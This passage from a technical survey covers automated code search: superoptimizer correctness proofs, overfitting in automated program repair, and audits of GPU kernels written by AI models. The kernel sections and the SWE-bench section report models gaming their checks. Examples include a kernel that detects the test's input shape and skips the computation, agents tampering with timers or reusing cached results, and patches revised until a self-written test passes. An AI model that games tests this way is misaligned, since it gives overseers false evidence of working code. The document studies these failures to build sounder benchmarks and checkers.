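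The fourth example, a function that cycles through three values, took 51% less time. However, the four instructions printed in the thesis return the last of the three values whatever the input. If the listing is complete, the largest gain in the replication came from an incorrect program. Kowalewski also tried STOKE on new programs. Its version of a route-length function passed every test it had generated, then crashed. For two programs with loops, a combined 24 hours of searching found nothing.

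Schaap (2022), in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, compared STOKE with the much newer GCC 12.1 on three programs, checking correctness only with randomly generated tests. On a floating-point version of Massalin's sign function, STOKE's code gave the wrong answer at zero in all five runs. Massalin had put 0 among the first three test inputs by hand, whereas a random 64-bit pattern encodes zero only about once in 9 × 10¹⁸ draws. For a program that adds up evenly spaced numbers, the one rewrite STOKE found could loop forever. The best valid gain was 1.07%, on a program that searches for a zero of a polynomial. GCC's code for that program was clearly faster than STOKE's once Schaap allowed GCC to relax the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

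Schaap's three programs are a small sample, and two are built around loops, which STOKE cannot optimize as a whole. They are weak evidence of how well STOKE speeds up straight-line code, but good evidence of the kinds of errors it makes when only tests check its results. STOKE's maintainers have since stopped active work on it.

Demir (2022), in *Evaluating Souper*, could not consistently reproduce Souper's published results. Souper no longer linked with the LLVM version used in the original experiments. One build of Clang succeeded in 51 minutes, but an identical setup later failed. Splitting the work into stages produced about 279,000 fragments to optimize, which would have taken an estimated 45 days. These problems show how quickly a research optimizer can become unusable as the compiler around it changes, but they do not show that the original results were wrong.

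### CryptOpt: measured speed and a machine-checked proof

Cryptographic arithmetic suits this kind of search because it consists of long stretches of simple operations without branches. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search with timing on the target processor. It starts from a correct program and makes only edits that should preserve its meaning, such as reordering independent operations or choosing another instruction for an addition. It tries 20 random starting points for 1,000 edits each, then continues the best one for another 180,000. For each edit, it runs the old and new versions many times in random order and compares their median times. Kuepper and colleagues found these measurements surprisingly hard to get right. Running the search on a different machine from the target sometimes even gave better results, apparently because that machine's timings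 were more stable.

A separate checker compares the winning program with the original. The team proved the checker correct in Coq, a proof assistant, so nobody has to trust the search or a general-purpose solver. Their theorem establishes that the output is right for all inputs within the stated ranges, that the program restores the registers its caller depends on, and that it leaves other memory untouched. The programs ranged from 51 to 1,281 instructions, and the average check took from less than a tenth of a second to about five minutes, depending on the function. STOKE mostly failed on the same functions. It had not generated correct code from scratch after more than three days, and most attempts to improve compiled code timed out or gave invalid programs.

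On ten Intel and AMD processors, CryptOpt's routines were on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. Most of that advantage disappeared when the routines replaced expert-tuned code in complete encryption operations. One OpenSSL implementation went from 530,000 processor cycles to 524,000, while another slowed from 455,000 to 461,000. The search therefore roughly matched the experts with far less human effort, and it also produced a proof of equivalence.

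Cryptographic code must also take the same time for every secret key, because an attacker could otherwise learn the key from timings. The main theorem doesn't cover this requirement. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that their edits preserve constant timing because they never add a branch or memory access that depends on secret data. Ordinary compilers don't provide this assurance. Dankbaar (2024) found in *The disappearance of constant-time execution* that Clang from version 17 on could turn constant-time source code into variable-time programs in cases where earlier versions had not.

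### Proofs that hold under stated conditions

Some rewrites are correct only under certain conditions, such as when two arrays don't overlap in memory. Conditionally correct superoptimization, which extended STOKE in 2015, looks for conditions under which a faster program is equivalent to the original and proves that it is equivalent under them. The program can check for overlap when it runs and use the original code if it finds any.

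The momentum formulas that differ between Caffe and PyTorch show how this could help with a training pipeline. Suppose the running sum starts at zero, the first two gradients are *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the learning rates are η₁ and η₂. At the second step, Caffe subtracts αη₁*g*₁ + η₂*g*₂ from the parameter, while PyTorch subtracts η₂(α*g*₁ + *g*₂). The two differ by

α*g*₁(η₁ − η₂)

A checker that treats the rates as unknowns finds this difference at once and gives the condition for equivalence, η₁ = η₂, which is an unstated assumption of any test at a constant learning rate. An engineer could then forbid the swap in any run whose schedule changes the learning rate.

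### Proofs about tensor programs

A neural network may perform trillions of arithmetic operations, far too many for an instruction-level checker. It can be described much more briefly as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, with a whole matrix multiplication counted as one step. In 2019, TASO enumerated graphs of up to four operations and ran them on random integers to find pairs with the same outputs. A theorem prover then tried to prove each pair equivalent from a list of properties, such as the fact that matrix multiplication distributes over addition. One typical rewrite turns two multiplications that share an input into a single larger one. TASO ran networks up to 2.8 times as fast as existing frameworks. People write the list of properties, and if one is wrong, the prover could accept two graphs that aren't equivalent.

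Mirage, published in 2025, also searches over how a GPU divides the work among kernels and threads. It tests candidates on random inputs, with a mathematical guarantee that a wrong one is unlikely to pass. If two programs compute different polynomials of degree at most *d*, using whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, they agree on at most a fraction *d*/*p* of inputs, so a wrong variant can't fail on only a tiny share of them. With *d* = 10 and *p* near two billion, a single random test has at most a 1 in 200 million chance of missing the difference. Mirage extends the argument to programs with division and a limited use of exponentials, which many language-model operations need.

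### Language models as the source of candidates

None of these checkers depends on how a candidate was produced. DeepMind's AlphaDev used a trained agent to search for short sorting routines in 2023, and a language model can also propose candidates. LPO, a 2025 system, prompts a language model to improve fragments of LLVM code. A solver-based checker called Alive2 then compares the new version with the original, and LPO returns any counterexample to the model for another attempt. LPO has found optimizations that LLVM lacked, and LLVM's developers have confirmed some of them.

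A sound checker also removes the limit that Stroebl and colleagues described for models that keep writing programs until one passes. Every program that passes is equivalent to the original, so extra attempts can only help. This holds as long as the model cannot change the checker, the reference program or the conditions on the inputs. An agent that can choose the conditions could pick a set that no input satisfies, and any program would then count as equivalent. Someone therefore has to read the conditions, though they are usually much shorter than the code.

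### What a proof leaves open in a training pipeline

Rounding is the largest gap in these equivalence proofs. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A checker that requires identical bits would therefore reject most useful changes to the order of a sum, while one that uses exact arithmetic would accept them all, including some that would ruin a training run. Language models, for example, use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Good implementations first subtract the largest score from every score. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so a search could delete the step and still get its proof. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so without the step a score of 100 would produce an infinity. An exact-arithmetic proof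 therefore needs a numerical test as well, with both typical and extreme inputs.

These tools' proofs also have gaps in covering memory and concurrency. Souper stops at any load from memory and at any floating-point or vector instruction, so it could check very little of a typical GPU kernel. STOKE models memory, but only for a single thread. Mirage's guarantee covers its graph of the computation but not the GPU code generated from it, where a missing synchronization step could let one thread read a value before another has written it. An equivalence proof also doesn't show that a variant is faster, so the selected variant still needs to be timed again on the full pipeline.

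For a training pipeline, these limits leave the following division of work.

| Layer | What a checker could prove | What still needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Short integer routines, such as index calculations, match exactly | Order and mix of the data, loading speed |
| Kernels | Old and new versions agree in exact arithmetic | Rounding, overflow, thread timing, speed |
| Parallelism | The divided computation equals the undivided one in exact arithmetic | Hangs, memory use, speed |
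| Optimizer and schedule | A rewritten formula gives the same updates under any schedule | Any new update rule or schedule |
| Architecture | Merged or reordered operations compute the same function | Any new layer or size |
| Evaluation | A faster version of a metric gives the same score | Whether the metric measures the right thing |

Parallelism plans, which split a model across many GPUs, are better candidates for equivalence proofs than their complexity suggests, because the undivided model is a precise reference to check them against. TrainVerify, a 2025 system, checks that such a plan is mathematically equivalent to the original model, and it has been applied to plans for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Like Mirage, it checks equivalence in exact arithmetic.

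Edits that change a program's output can't be proved equivalent to the original, and they include many of the hyperparameter and capacity changes that Chi and colleagues counted. A checker could still confirm that the rest of an agent's edit, such as a rewritten kernel submitted with a new learning rate, doesn't change the output.

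## Program repair and genetic improvement judged by held-out tests

Most automated program repair tools use a test suite to judge a fix. They can't rely on a proof that the new version is equivalent to the old one, because the old one contains the bug. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tool searches for a variant that passes every test. Since 2015, researchers have rechecked many of these repairs with tests that the search never ran, and their results are some of the most direct measurements of how often code search overfits its harness.

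### How GenProg evolves a patch

GenProg applies genetic improvement to fixing bugs, as Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). It takes a C program, the tests that fail because of the bug, and the tests that already pass. Each variant is a patch, stored as a list of edits to the original program. An edit deletes a statement, replaces it, or inserts another statement before it. GenProg copies every replacement or inserted statement from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

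To decide where to edit, GenProg records which statements each test runs. Statements that only failing tests run get a weight of 1, those that both failing and passing tests run get 0.1, and those that no test runs get 0. The search then starts from a few dozen random patches and scores each by the tests it passes, counting the tests that originally failed more heavily. To save time, it runs only a random sample of the tests that originally passed, and runs the full suite only on patches that pass everything in the sample.

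The better patches become parents. GenProg joins two parents' lists of edits, drops each edit with probability one half, and adds a new random edit to the result. It stops at the first patch that passes the whole suite, or when it runs out of time.

Le Goues and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They found the bugs by searching each program's history for changes that made it pass tests it had failed before. They reported repairs for 55 bugs, and each repair cost $7.32 and took 96 minutes on average. *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair* (Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest, 2012) raised the count to 60 with better settings for the search. In both papers, a repair meant a patch that passed the tests.

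### The 2015 audit

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. They recompiled the patched programs, reran the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test in the suite used to accept them.

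GenProg accepted incorrect patches because the test harness was faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so GenProg accepted 137 patches that produced wrong output. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could change the result by breaking the script. The harness also ignored part of the exit code, so some crashes counted as passes.

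The other 110 GenProg patches were plausible, meaning they gave the right output on every test in the suite. Qi and colleagues analyzed each one by hand, compared it with the developers' fix, and wrote a new test to expose the fault wherever the existing tests had missed it. Only five of the 110 were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs correctly fixed | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
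|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 | 22 |

Most plausible patches, however complicated they looked, did no more than delete a statement or block, or make the program return or exit early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. Patches for a bug in the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow instead of correcting it. This brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

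Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces an if condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. This leaves fewer than 1,700 candidates for each bug. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg had found 18 and two. GenProg's evolutionary search had done no better than Kali's simple deletions. Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, though. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives the example of a PHP string-comparison function, where Kali's patch does the same thing as the developers' patch, which removed an if statement.

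Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the harness, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran the searches that had produced them. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, GenProg found no patches.

One reason was that GenProg could rarely have made the right edit. A newer tool, SPR, had correct patches for 20 of the bugs among its candidates, but GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a patch that was nearly right scored no better than one that did nothing. Theory predicts that most survivors will be wrong in this situation, where hardly any variants are correct and many incorrect ones pass the tests.

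The audit covered one benchmark, and 36 of its 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the program did, which a tool can hardly infer from a failing test. But Qi and colleagues also cite a study of Java bugs in which reviewers judged only 8 of 42 plausible patches undoubtedly correct.

### One suite to build the patch, another to judge it

Because expert review is slow, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite instead in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 buggy student submissions for six short programming assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification. KLEE, an automatic test generator, produced most of the other, which covered every branch of a reference solution.

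Smith and colleagues gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) and judged the patches with the held-out generated tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the average was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. These figures don't show how many patches were entirely correct.

The team also ran the tools with only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Patches built with more tests passed more of the held-out ones, though the relationship was loose. When the team swapped the two suites, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests had done on the generated ones.

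Nearly correct programs gained little from repair. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair's patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed. GenProg's results are harder to interpret, but its trend line showed net harm for programs that passed less than 75% of the tests and very little benefit above that. A working training pipeline is also a nearly correct program, so changes can break much more than they can fix.

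The students also overfit when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The students saw how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but never saw the tests themselves, so keeping the tests secret was not enough to prevent overfitting.

### Repairs that come from a solver

Some tools derive a repair from the tests instead of trying random edits. Angelix replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown, works out which values would make the tests pass, and uses a solver to find an expression that produces them. It prefers expressions close to the original. The repair provably meets the requirements Angelix took from the tests, but there may be very few of them.

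*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an expression that must equal 1 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Both *y* − *x* and *x* satisfy this. A second test requiring the value 3 when *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 would eliminate *x*, but 2*x* − 1 would still fit.

On a subset of the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one held-out test. For three other solver-based methods, 80% to 90% of patches failed. Le and colleagues also used bugs from programming contests, searching for patches with the contestants' tests and checking them with the organizers' tests. On these bugs, 44 of Angelix's 81 patches (54%) failed, as did 68% to 87% of the other methods' patches.

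On the student programs, using three quarters of the tests instead of one quarter lowered Angelix's failure rate only from 84% to about 79%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Smith and colleagues, because a patch can pass more of the held-out tests and still fail one. Angelix did about as well with generated tests as with the instructor's, but with two of the other methods, about 95% of the patches built from generated tests failed.

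### Language models and real issues

Language models can write new code and read a description of the bug, so they can propose correct fixes far more often than GenProg. But a newly reported bug seldom comes with a test, so many systems ask a model to write one from the description, then use it to choose or improve patches.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass a model-generated test fail to resolve the issue, using 449 real issues from Python projects. The same model wrote both the patch and the test, and the tests from the developers' own fix remained hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) did not resolve the issue. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) did not.

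The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise each patch that had failed the generated test. In each round it was given the test and the error output, and could change either the code or the test. With Claude, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them failed the final check. In one case, the web framework Django was displaying stored JSON data in Python's notation. The revised patch fixed the one example in the generated test, but replaced data that wasn't valid JSON with a placeholder for empty values. The developers' test required that data to appear.

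Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only that the test had failed, 8 of the 14 patches that eventually passed were still wrong. The developers' tests, which were better, helped much more. When Ahmed and colleagues revealed them, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other behavior covered by the project's existing tests.

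Some of the generated tests were probably wrong, and the study doesn't separate bad tests from bad patches. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the rates are a poor estimate for current agents. The higher failure rate among patches revised until they passed is more likely to persist, since it comes from optimizing against an imperfect test.

### Searches for speed

Lim, Guizzo and Petke (2020) looked for the same overfitting in searches that try to make programs faster. They used Gin, a genetic improvement tool for Java, on a triangle program and nine sorting programs of 14 to 52 lines each. A test generator produced suites for four coverage goals: lines, branches, conditions within branches, and small planted faults. They generated and tested 420,000 patches in 16 hours, then used a held-out suite to check for overfitting.

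The search found valid patches that passed the held-out tests. Among the generated suites, those built for branch coverage led to the least overfitting, though still a lot. Hand-written tests covered less of the code, yet their patches overfit significantly less. A suite's coverage did not usefully predict how much its patches would overfit. Coverage measures whether a test ran a line, not whether the test would fail on a wrong result. A person writing tests for a sorting routine is also likely to think of empty lists and repeated values.

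In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement of Software with Regression Test Selection*, Guizzo, Petke and colleagues worked on larger programs, speeding up seven widely used Java libraries while running only some of their tests. They then ran the full test suite on the best patch from each of 140 runs. Five patches failed when the tests had been chosen at random, one failed with STARTS, a tool that selects tests relevant to the changed code, and none failed with Ekstazi, a similar tool.

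These low rates are partly by design, because the two tools select the tests that a bad edit is most likely to fail. The full suite also can't detect changes to behavior that it doesn't test. In *Software Improvement with Gin* (2019), Petke and Brownlee report that their best patch ran 24% faster and passed the existing tests, but they doubt that it behaves as the developers intended.

A speed gain can also overfit the inputs used to time it. *MAGPIE* (2022) compared several kinds of search on programs that include MiniSAT, which solves logical formulas. Most MiniSAT variants that looked faster on both the training and validation inputs lost their advantage on the test inputs. The best ones still gained 9% to 17%, depending on the kind of search.

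### Failure rates by study

A related task is to write a whole program from examples of its inputs and outputs. In *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022), six search methods attempted this on small list-processing problems. Depending on the method, 82% to 96% of the programs that fit the given examples also passed 100 new ones. The method with the highest rate solved only 24 problems, which were relatively easy. The table shows these results beside those for repair and speed.

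| Study | What the search produced | Check after the search | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg repairs of open-source C programs | Expert analysis and new tests | 105 of 110 patches (95%) |
| Qi and colleagues | RSRepair repairs | Same | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Qi and colleagues | AE repairs | Same | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Smith and colleagues | GenProg repairs of student programs | Second test suite | 31% of tests for the average patch |
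| Le and colleagues | Angelix repairs of student programs | Second test suite | 61 of 81 (75%) |
| Le and colleagues | Angelix repairs of contest programs | Organizers' tests | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches, before revision | Developers' hidden tests | 50 of 229 (22%) |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4o patches, before revision | Developers' hidden tests | 58 of 176 (33%) |
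| *Iterative Genetic Improvement* | Small programs written from examples | 100 new examples | 4% to 18% |
| Guizzo and colleagues | Faster Java libraries, random test subsets | Full test suite | 5 of 140 (4%) |

Except in the row for Smith and colleagues, the rates count only variants that passed the tests used in the search. For the audited tools, this excludes the patches that the faulty harness wrongly accepted. The checks also differ in strictness. Experts who can write a test for each suspicious patch will find more faults than a fixed suite, and a full suite that overlaps with the search's own tests will find fewer. The language models' lower rates were measured on different bugs and tests, so the table can't show how much of the improvement is due to the models.

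### Why repair overfits more

In a search for a faster version of a program, the original already gives the right answers, so it can serve as its own specification, as *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020) notes. Any new input can become a test, because the original program supplies the expected output.

Program repair has no correct program to compare patches against for the behavior that needs to change. Often a single failing test describes that behavior, and every patch that passes this test and the others looks equally good. Generating more tests helps only a little, because each test needs an expected output and the only program available to supply it has the bug. In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), generated tests for 224 Java bugs changed which patches the tools produced but did little to eliminate overfitting patches.

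A speed-up search also starts from a correct program and can always fall back on it, whereas a repair tool has to change something. These are good reasons to expect more overfitting in repair, but none of these studies ran both kinds of search on the same programs with the same checks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In a training pipeline, faster kernels, new ways of splitting work across GPUs and quicker data loading mostly resemble speed-up search, because the old code can supply the expected outputs. A new optimizer, schedule, architecture or data mixture is more like repair, because it has to behave differently from the old code and has no correct output to match. Validation loss is much more informative than one failing test, since it covers many examples and is close to what the engineer wants, but it measures only some of the consequences of a change. For example, an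 agent might remove gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates, because no such update occurred in its short trials. Work on evaluation code resembles speed-up search if the agent makes an existing metric faster, and repair if it introduces a new one.

Agents also repair programs when a training run crashes. If the run stops because of an invalid loss, an agent can keep it going by skipping the batches involved or by deleting the check that stopped it. Either might occasionally be right, as some of Kali's deletions were, so someone needs to read the patch. Kali's results also suggest an easy way to check the tests, by deleting the code that the agent edited and running them again. If the tests still pass, they can't show that the agent's version of that code works.

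## Audits of GPU kernels written by AI models

Several audits since 2025 have shown that much of the speed AI models seemed to gain by writing GPU kernels was not real. The false gains came from baselines slower than the code engineers run, correctness tests that wrong kernels could pass, and timers that missed part of the work. These problems arose in what ought to be an easy case for automated code search. The existing code, usually written in the PyTorch framework, supplies the right output for any input, and the score is just running time.

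### KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of 250 tasks in which a language model gets a piece of PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that one kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. The harness compares the outputs of the old and new code on five random inputs and times both. The score, fastₚ, is the share of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, so fast₀ counts every correct kernel and fast₁ counts only those that beat PyTorch.

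In early 2025, models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average with a single attempt. Feedback from the compiler, the tests and a profiler raised the best fast₁ from 12% to 43% at Level 1 and from 36% to 72% at Level 2. With 100 attempts per task instead of one, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4% to 37% at Level 2. But more attempts also give a search more chances to find gaps in its harness.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that used evolutionary search to turn PyTorch operations into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations and published an archive of the kernels. Within days, outside programmers reran some of them and found that one kernel, advertised at about 150 times PyTorch's speed, was roughly three times slower than PyTorch. The test harness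 had a memory flaw that let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the computation.

Sakana confirmed the flaw, said the agent had also exploited weaknesses in some of the benchmark's tasks, and promised to revise its claims. Later that year it released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel under varied inputs and settings. The new benchmark also covers backward passes, which compute gradients during training, and uses language models to screen kernels for errors.

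Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, reviewed kernels from Sakana's archive for 59 KernelBench problems. For each problem, a language model read the fastest kernel that had passed the tests, then the next fastest, until it accepted one. It read 450 kernels and accepted 52. By Sakana's own timings, those 52 were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

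### A faster baseline

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed both the baseline and the test inputs. The team, from Meta and Stanford, included one of KernelBench's creators. They gave seven leading models five independent attempts at each problem and kept the fastest correct kernel. They averaged the speedups with the geometric mean, in which a kernel twice as fast and another half as fast cancel out. Under the original rules, kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Under the new rules, they averaged 0.88, slower than the code they replaced, and kernels from the other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80.

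Most of the drop came from one PyTorch setting. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have Tensor Cores, which are units built for multiplying matrices. The original baseline multiplied 32-bit matrices at full precision on the GPU's slower general-purpose cores. A mode called TF32 rounds the numbers slightly and sends the work to the Tensor Cores, which are up to eight times as fast. Engineers can turn it on with one line of code. A generated kernel that used the Tensor Cores therefore looked much faster than PyTorch, even though an engineer could have gotten about the same speed with that one line.

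### Harder test inputs

The original tests used inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also ran each kernel on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected kernels that failed on any of the four sets.

A kernel for ReLU, one of the simplest operations in a neural network, illustrates why this matters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

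ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves the test's inputs, which were all between 0 and 1, unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test, which the prompt had included, and if so returned the input as it was. The harness recorded a correct kernel 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Compared with a kernel that merely matched PyTorch, this one result raises the geometric mean speedup over 100 problems by about 6%. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposes the fault, because the correct output is then zero. Changing the dimensions would not expose it, because the kernel ran a proper ReLU on inputs of any other size.

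Other wrong kernels contained ordinary numerical mistakes. Models often computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This is correct in exact arithmetic, so a proof that ignores rounding would not reveal the problem. On a computer, the two terms can be nearly equal, and subtracting them then leaves mostly rounding error. One such kernel was off by less than 0.0001 on the original inputs and by 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

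A tighter tolerance is another possible remedy. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. But a tight tolerance also rejects correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's average speedup at Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of the rejected kernels were slow.

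In three Level 2 problems, the PyTorch code outputs zero for every input. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that return zeros directly, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. These kernels are correct, so no correctness test or even proof of equivalence would reject them, but their speedups don't measure skill at writing kernels. Zhang and colleagues excluded the three problems. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's corrected Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

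### How much each correction explains

For GPT-5.5, the baseline accounts for most of the decline, especially at Level 2, where matrix multiplication takes up much of the running time. The last column shows the baseline's share of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive slowdowns can be added together.

| Level | Original rules | After the first correction | After both | Share of the decline due to the baseline |
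|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the 250 problems each correction affected. The baseline alone affected 21.2%, the hidden inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. The baseline counts as affecting a problem if it cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and the hidden inputs count if at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a new one. These figures combine all seven models, so a single model would have fewer affected problems. The two thresholds are too different for a direct comparison.

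### Is the new baseline fair?

The new baseline still favors the models in one respect. PyTorch has a compiler that fuses operations automatically, but Zhang and colleagues left it off, partly because it fails on some kinds of code. With the compiler on, the gap at Levels 2 and 3 would probably be wider.

However, the TF32 setting may be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalizes models that use NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. Some of these models' kernels may have run the library at full precision while the baseline used TF32. An engineer could switch those kernels to TF32 too, so 0.88 may understate what they could achieve.

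The team also tested the models in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, and the prompt told the models which format to optimize for. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed at Level 2 and 1.12 times at Level 3, but still only 0.90 times at Level 1. Fewer kernels were correct than in the 32-bit test, with the share at Level 2 falling from 99% to 84.5%.

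Zhang and colleagues attribute the Level 2 result to fusion. Fusing operations saves trips to memory, which take up a larger share of the time when the multiplication is faster, as it is in BF16. In one problem, the same strategy ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers and 1.70 times in BF16. But they estimate that the operations GPT-5.5 fused took only 0.15 of 0.95 milliseconds in the 32-bit version. Failing to save that time can't explain a nearly fivefold slowdown, but running the matrix multiplication at full precision could.

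A search can still be useful when its average speedup is below 1, because an engineer can keep the old code wherever the new kernel is slower. Even against the faster baseline, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of problems. One of its kernels fused the seven steps of the GELU operation, ran 8.5 times as fast and used about half the memory.

The test was single-turn, so the models received no error messages or timings. It covered only inference, the use of a finished model, on one type of GPU. Training also needs backward passes, and its kernels must stay accurate over many thousands of updates.

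### The kernels that still looked fast

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed the source code of all 453 and flagged the same six. People checked the six and found that two were legitimate, because they only fixed the size of a loop in advance, which is normal practice in CUDA. The other four, 0.9% of the 453, were exploits. When the team removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels, all four exploits disappeared.

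One of the four kernels multiplied a table of predictions by the wrong entries of a second array. The output was an average over about a billion random numbers, so the mistakes averaged out and barely changed it. A test on random data can easily miss this kind of error.

The number of wrong kernels is probably higher than four. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over edge cases such as invalid numbers. If all of these count as faults, about 10% of the surviving kernels differ from the original on some inputs. The edge cases matter in a training pipeline because a kernel that hides an invalid number could hide the first sign of a failing run.

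Some kernels ran faster but used more memory, and the original benchmark did not measure memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% increased peak memory use. The model saved memory on 82% of Level 1 problems but only 36% of Level 3 problems. In training, a faster kernel that needs more memory can force a smaller batch size or stop the run.

### Timing and the hardware limit

The best figures on faulty timing come from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which had agents speed up 235 problems, including 46 backward passes, taken from 124 AI models. Automatic checks and a language-model reviewer rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault, in 259 of them, was arithmetic at a lower precision than the problem required, a correctness fault that tighter tolerances can catch. The other 330, about 8% of all submissions, interfered with the timing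 by altering the timer, doing work where it wasn't recording, or reusing earlier results instead of computing them again.

These percentages are shares of submissions and don't show how much of the apparent speed was false. Because a search keeps the fastest candidate, even a small share of faulty timings could produce many of the winners. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues' harness locks the GPU's clock speed and checks that the timing functions are unchanged. It also clears the GPU's cache and copies the inputs before every timed run. A person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

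SOL-ExecBench replaces the comparison with PyTorch by a comparison with the hardware. A kernel can't finish before the chip has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so its shortest possible time is roughly

*T*ₘᵢₙ = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

If a kernel takes time *T* and the baseline takes *T*₀, its score is

*S* = 1 / [1 + (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / (*T*₀ − *T*ₘᵢₙ)]

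A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. With PyTorch as the baseline, the agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

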